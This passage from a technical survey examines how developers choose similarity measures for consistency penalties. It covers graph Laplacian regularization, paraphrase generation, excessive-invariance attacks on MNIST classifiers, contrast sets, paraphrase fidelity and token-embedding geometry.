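- Raising the differences to a power p larger than 2 penalises spikes more heavily. *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2016) finds that degenerate solutions occur whenever p is at most d. At the other extreme, an infinite p penalises only the steepest slope, and the solution no longer depends on where the unlabelled data are dense. The paper suggests p = d + 1 as a compromise, but notes that a developer may not know the data's real dimension.
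- *Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (2018) changes the weights of the connections and proves that the solution then approaches the labelled values continuously as the data grow.
- Applying the Laplacian repeatedly also penalises spikes more, but *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* shows that they can return if the connection distance shrinks too slowly.

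Avoiding spikes doesn't ensure that the unlabelled data improve accuracy. Lafferty and Wasserman proved in 2007 that the worst-case error of some common graph Laplacian methods falls no faster, as labels are added, than that of methods that use only the labelled data. They also constructed methods that gain from unlabelled data. The gain depends on a real connection between where the inputs lie and what their labels are, and that connection can't be confirmed from unlabelled data.

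These results concern functions that can take any value at each point. A neural network's parameters affect many inputs at once, so it may be unable to form such narrow spikes, and the thresholds don't transfer directly to reward models. But developers still must choose a distance before connecting any points. For text this is usually an embedding distance, so the graph only refines an existing measure of similarity.

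### Generated equivalents

A developer can create new inputs that should be equivalent to existing ones, instead of measuring the distance between existing inputs. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes this as standard practice for agents that learn from images. Some methods treat shifted or recoloured copies of an image as similar to the original, and others treat images close together in time as similar.

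For text, developers write transformations by hand, ask a language model for paraphrases, and discard variants whose embedding similarity to the original falls below a threshold. They often combine these techniques, and Wu and colleagues used all three to build reWordBench.

A hand-written transformation, such as swapping the order of two answers, is reliable if its author knows that the change can't matter for the task. Agarwal and colleagues showed that this knowledge is specific to the task by adding colour to their jumping game, so that the agent had to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Training on recoloured images had helped in the original game, but now it taught the agent to ignore colour and hindered it on unseen versions with red obstacles.

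Paraphrasing with a language model produces more varied changes but assumes that the model preserves whatever matters. The developer can check a sample, but even if 100 pairs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 1,500 bad pairs in a set of 50,000.

Using an embedding threshold means assuming that the embedding places texts close together because they are similar in the ways that matter, and that one cut-off suits every subject. The same threshold can also be strict in one embedding model and loose in another, much like the tolerances that Ding and colleagues compared. Wu and colleagues accepted some variants as equivalent using a threshold lower than the similarities in Shen and colleagues' Contrast Instructions, where the paired prompts need different answers.

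Thresholds cause a further problem when a penalty treats every pair that passes as equivalent. If A must score the same as B, and B the same as C, then A must score the same as C, even if A and C would fail the threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2 degrees, so five such steps in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, a similarity of roughly zero. Linking every similar pair in a large dataset is likely to create many such chains, but developers can avoid most of them by comparing each variant only with its original.

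### What each source requires

| Source | What the developer must already have | Which inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | people who can recognise comparable cases or unfair differences, and a tolerance | the cases people judged, and new ones if the learned distance generalises |
| Consequences | the rewards and next-state probabilities, or a reasonably good policy | states for which these are known |
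| The data's shape | an initial distance, enough labels, and reason to believe that outputs change slowly where data are dense | all the collected inputs |
| Generated equivalents | knowledge of which changes never matter, or a generator that preserves what does | the variants generated |

In some tasks, developers can use one source of similarity judgments to check another. For example, they can rename the variables in a program, run both versions and keep the pair only if both pass and fail the same tests. They can check the final answers of mathematical solutions in a similar way, but not the quality of the explanations.

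Advice, summaries and open conversation have no such test. A developer can easily generate variants, but only people can establish whether two versions deserve the same score. EXPLORE could learn from people's judgments of generated pairs, including the pairs they reject. But it would work within an existing embedding, so it couldn't recover a distinction the embedding had already lost.

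## Tests of whether a chosen similarity is the right one

A similarity measure can separate inputs that should get the same answer, or group inputs that should get different ones. Most robustness tests check only for the first error. They change an input slightly and count how often the model's answer changes, so a model that ignores something important can still pass. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tests for the second error, which leads to excessive invariance.

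### Digits that changed while the answer did not

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Other researchers had trained classifiers to keep their answer whenever an image changed by less than a set limit. Some limits cap the number of pixels that change, and others cap the change in any pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. The attack looks for changes within these limits that turn one digit into another:

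1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images by amounts that shouldn't change which digit they show. Find the version closest to the test image, perhaps a 3.
3. To change few pixels, copy only those groups of pixels that turn the 8 into a 3. To stay within a brightness limit, move every pixel towards the 3 by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

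The successful few-pixel attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand.

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. This happened for 55% of the few-pixel images, 21% of the images with a brightness limit of 0.3 and 37% of those with a limit of 0.4. The hand-edited images succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. (The detailed counts for the 100 few-pixel images add up to 107, so at least one is wrong.)

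The next table shows two rates for four of the six classifiers in the study. "Holds" is how often the classifier gives the original label under an ordinary attack, which assumes the digit stays the same. "Follows" is how often it agrees with people on the images whose digit did change.

| Classifier | Few pixels: holds | Few pixels: follows | Brightness 0.3: holds | Brightness 0.3: follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
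| no defence | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| built to resist few-pixel changes | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| trained against brightness changes up to 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |

All four defended classifiers agreed with people about the changed digits less often than the undefended one did, and the two that best resisted brightness changes never agreed. The last column covers only about 21 images, so the undefended classifier's 33% is seven images.

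Another classifier was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test images under any brightness change up to 0.4. On the 100 images changed automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees correct answers only if no change of that size alters the digit.

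Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers with increasing limits. Classifiers trained with higher limits were less likely to change their answer when the digit changed, and this excessive invariance extended beyond the limit used in training. A classifier trained at 0.2 was right on only 6% of images under ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet when changes of 0.3 turned one digit into another, it was already less likely than an undefended classifier to give the new digit.

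*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier version of the attack and showed that rounding pixels to black or white can make images of a 1 and a 4 identical.

### Why no limit avoids both errors

Some harmless changes to an image are larger than the smallest change that alters its digit. A low limit on the size of changes the classifier must ignore lets it react to those harmless changes, while a high limit makes it ignore the change that alters the digit.

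A distance would avoid this conflict if it placed every input closer to all inputs with the same correct answer than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned and prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the task itself. To classify images of digits, a developer with an aligned distance could store one example of each digit and give every new image the label of the nearest example, which would always be right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance: 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. A developer who still needs to train a model therefore has to work with an imperfect distance and find out where it fails.

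High accuracy on test data doesn't rule out excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a small theoretical model. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has these features:

- x₁ = z/2, whose sign determines the correct answer.
- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
- d further features, each very noisy and only slightly related to z.

k is large in the real world. With k = 100, x₂ matches the answer 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. But people who compile datasets remove unusual examples, which strengthens accidental patterns. If this lowers k to 1.02, x₂ matches the answer 99% of the time.

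A classifier that uses only x₂ is 99% accurate on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its answer. But a change just above 0.5 reverses the sign of x₁ and with it the correct answer, while the classifier's answer stays the same. A classifier that combines all the features has the opposite fault, because small changes to the d noisy features, each on the order of 1/√d, can add up and reverse its answer when the correct answer hasn't changed. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature like x₂. It predicts an 8 fairly well in the dataset, but presumably not among handwritten digits in general.

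If the developer knows that x₂ is irrelevant, randomising it in the training data forces the classifier to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried a similar remedy on MNIST by rotating and shifting digits during training. The classifiers then agreed with people more often, but those trained with large brightness limits still did worse than an undefended classifier.

The human study covers only MNIST, because no classifier for more complex images was robust enough for this test. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in those images. They show that replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the image by the same pixel distance as adding noise that nobody would notice.

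### Small edits that reverse the answer

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) studies this trade-off in language models. It calls a model fickle if its answer changes when the input's meaning doesn't, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. It proposes a training method to reduce both faults.

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, test for obstinacy. People who know a task make small edits to existing test items, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Someone might change "I was never bored" to "I was always bored" in a film review, move a deadline by a day, or replace "<" with "<=" in a program. Kaushik and colleagues similarly asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible.

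Scoring the items in each set together shows whether a model is obstinate, meaning that it ignores an edit that changes the correct answer. Suppose each set has two items with opposite answers. An obstinate model gets exactly one item right in every set, so its accuracy per item is 50%, the same as random guessing. But it never gets both right, whereas random guessing would do so a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues' Contrast Instructions apply a similar idea to reward models, which scored close to chance.

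Paraphrase tests and contrast sets therefore measure different abilities. Wu and colleagues describe reWordBench as complementary to sensitivity tests, and a high score on it would not show that a reward model detects a missing "not".

### How often paraphrases change the meaning

A paraphrase penalty depends on paraphrases that keep the original meaning. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different models preserve the meaning when they reword questions from TruthfulQA, a 790-question test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each reworded question meant the same as the original. A higher diversity score means more varied wording.

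| Paraphrasing model | Meaning preserved | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Hallucination-R1, a trained version of Qwen2.5-3B | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |

The failure rate ranges from about 1% to 35%. The two Qwen3 models were the most faithful, but Yu and colleagues describe their output as conservative or nearly copied, which leaves little difference in wording for a consistency penalty to act on. The larger Qwen2.5 model and DeepSeek-V3 varied the wording much more and failed only about 4% of the time. A second table gives slightly different success rates for these two models, 93.2% and 97.7%.

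The instructions asked for confusing wording, including double negatives and nested clauses, so ordinary paraphrases may be less likely to change the meaning. But these were short questions, and the risk grows with length. If each sentence of a response independently had a 1.3% chance of changing meaning when paraphrased, a 20-sentence response would have a 23% chance of containing at least one such change.

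Yu and colleagues also checked DeepSeek-V3's judgments against people's. At least three graduate students with a background in language processing labelled each of 500 Hallucination-R1 paraphrases of 100 questions. By majority vote, 83% preserved the meaning. DeepSeek-V3 put the same measure at 87.5% for the full set. Two other language models put it at 83.7% and 85.8%. With only 100 questions, the gap between people and DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance. But similar totals can also hide disagreements about individual pairs, which are what a penalty acts on. DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own paraphrases in one row of the table, and its verdicts had been used to train Hallucination-R1.

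The same study gives evidence for invariance where the meaning is unchanged. GPT-5 answered 645 of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, but for 14.6% of these it gave a wrong answer to at least one of five paraphrases that the judge accepted. The figure for Qwen2.5-3B was 87%. Some of these failures may be judging errors, but a gap this large between models suggests many are real.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on accepted paraphrases paired with the correct answers. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, the model answered every accepted paraphrase correctly for 16.9% of questions, up from 6.1% before fine-tuning. It answered at least one correctly for 35.4%, down from 38.3%. Fine-tuning made the model more consistent on questions it could already sometimes answer, but did not increase the number of questions it could answer.

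These rates don't apply to pairs selected by an embedding threshold, such as some in reWordBench. A developer who uses a threshold has to measure its error rate on a labelled sample, separately for each embedding model and subject.

### Context that may be relevant

Some pairs are doubtful even when it is clear how the two prompts differ. In one training pair from Africa and Mani, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The altered prompt adds "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns." Consistency training teaches the model to respond as if the user hadn't written this.

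Invariance is arguably right here, because emergency savings have to be available at short notice even if the user is willing to take risks. The models in this experiment had also learned to give harmful financial advice, and the added sentence invites more of it. If keeping the fund safe is the right advice for both users, a model that abandons it after one sentence has a fault worth correcting.

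But financial advisers ordinarily ask about risk tolerance, because suitable investments depend on it. Even if it doesn't change the recommendation here, it probably changes the best response, since a good adviser would explain why an emergency fund is different and might suggest taking risks with other savings. Training the model to reproduce the plain answer removes that explanation. It could also teach the model to disregard risk tolerance when it should affect the recommendation, such as when someone asks about a pension 30 years away. Gautam and colleagues saw this kind of overgeneralisation when training against one harmful persona also stopped a model from adopting harmless ones.

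Africa and Mani's example about the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 has a similar problem. In the altered prompt, the user suggests 14 instead of 7, explains that dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, and asks whether this is right. The user is therefore asking for a check of their reasoning as well as an answer. The remainder is correct, and the user's mistake was to stop there instead of going on to divide 21 by 14. A copy of the response to the plain prompt would give the right number but might not tell the user what went wrong.

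In both examples, a penalty that compared only the recommendation or the final number would avoid much of the conflict, because the rest of the response could change freely. The penalty would need a reliable way to extract the part it compares, which is easy for a number and harder for advice. It also wouldn't settle cases where people disagree about whether the recommendation itself should change.

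### Whether token embeddings form a smooth surface

Some penalties rely on the geometry of embeddings instead of a list of pairs. Graph methods, for example, assume that the data lie near a smooth surface, or manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on the token embeddings of four open language models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token. Doubling r multiplies the count by four on a flat sheet and by eight in a three-dimensional solid. The slope of a log-log plot of the count against r therefore estimates the local dimension. On a smooth, gently curved manifold, this slope should stay the same as r grows, so a significant change is evidence against the assumption that the tokens lie on one. A looser version of this assumption, the fibre bundle hypothesis, allows for noise around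 the surface and lets the slope fall as r grows, but not rise.

| Model | Tokens | Reject the manifold | Reject the fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | up to 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | up to 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

The test rejected the manifold assumption for only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so a few exceptions are enough to rule it out. Failing to reject the assumption for the other tokens doesn't confirm it. The embeddings could also lie on a manifold that is sharply curved in places. Robinson and colleagues estimated how much curvature to allow by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

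One prediction is that a prompt containing an irregular token will get less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one. A theorem about when irregularities carry through to a model's output supports this, but it covers "generic" transformers, so a particular trained model could be an exception. The experiment on real responses is left to future work.

*Curved Inference* (2025) points out that these are static embeddings and that the irregularities may not persist once the model has processed context. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) cites other studies in which the local dimension also varies strongly in contextual embeddings. Researchers have responded differently to these findings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that small neighbourhoods lie near one or a few smooth surfaces, while the central hypothesis of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large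 Language Models* (2026) is still a single smooth manifold at each layer.

A negative result doesn't invalidate every penalty in embedding space. Random noise and worst-case search move through the full space of possible embeddings, which is smooth however the tokens are arranged. They also tend to stay close to the starting point. In one GPT-2 example, the estimated dimension changes at a distance of about 3.9 units from the token. SMART's worst-case search is limited to 10⁻⁵ per coordinate, so with 768 coordinates it moves less than 0.0003 in total. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a penalty on that scale operates far from any such irregularity.

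The result matters more for graph Laplacians and for noise drawn towards neighbouring tokens. If the dimension varies, a single radius can include many neighbours of one token and none of another. Robinson and colleagues also warn that distance along the surface may not match any difference in meaning. "Hot" could lie next to "cold" even on a perfectly smooth surface, so finding such a surface wouldn't have validated the similarity measure either.

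### Checks before and during training

A developer can test a similarity measure with groups of three texts: an original, a rewording that should get the same answer, and a small edit that should get a different one. For "Take the tablets with food", the rewording could be "Eat something when you take the tablets" and the edit "Take the tablets without food". The measure passes if it places the rewording closer to the original than the edit. If it fails, no distance threshold can include the rewording and exclude the edit. The share of groups on which the measure passes estimates how well it is aligned in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, at least for the kinds of edit in the sample.

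During training, each invariance test needs a sensitivity test on the same subject, so that the developer can stop raising the penalty weight when sensitivity begins to fall. Contrast pairs could have shown, for example, whether Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty made their reward model less sensitive to meaning on Chat Hard.

People should also inspect a sample of the training pairs and judge whether both inputs deserve the same answer, which can differ from whether they mean the same thing. To test added context, such as the user's risk tolerance, some raters could write the best response to the prompt without it and others to the prompt with it. If the responses differ in substance, the context is relevant.

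A random sample of pairs estimates the share that are invalid but can understate their influence on the penalty. Suppose 2% of pairs are invalid and their scores differ by 0.5, while the scores of valid pairs differ by 0.05. With a squared penalty, the invalid pairs contribute 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 to the average and the valid pairs contribute 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.00245, so the invalid 2% account for about two thirds of the penalty. Reviewers should therefore also read the pairs with the largest penalties, which will include both the model's worst inconsistencies and pairs that were wrongly treated as equivalent.
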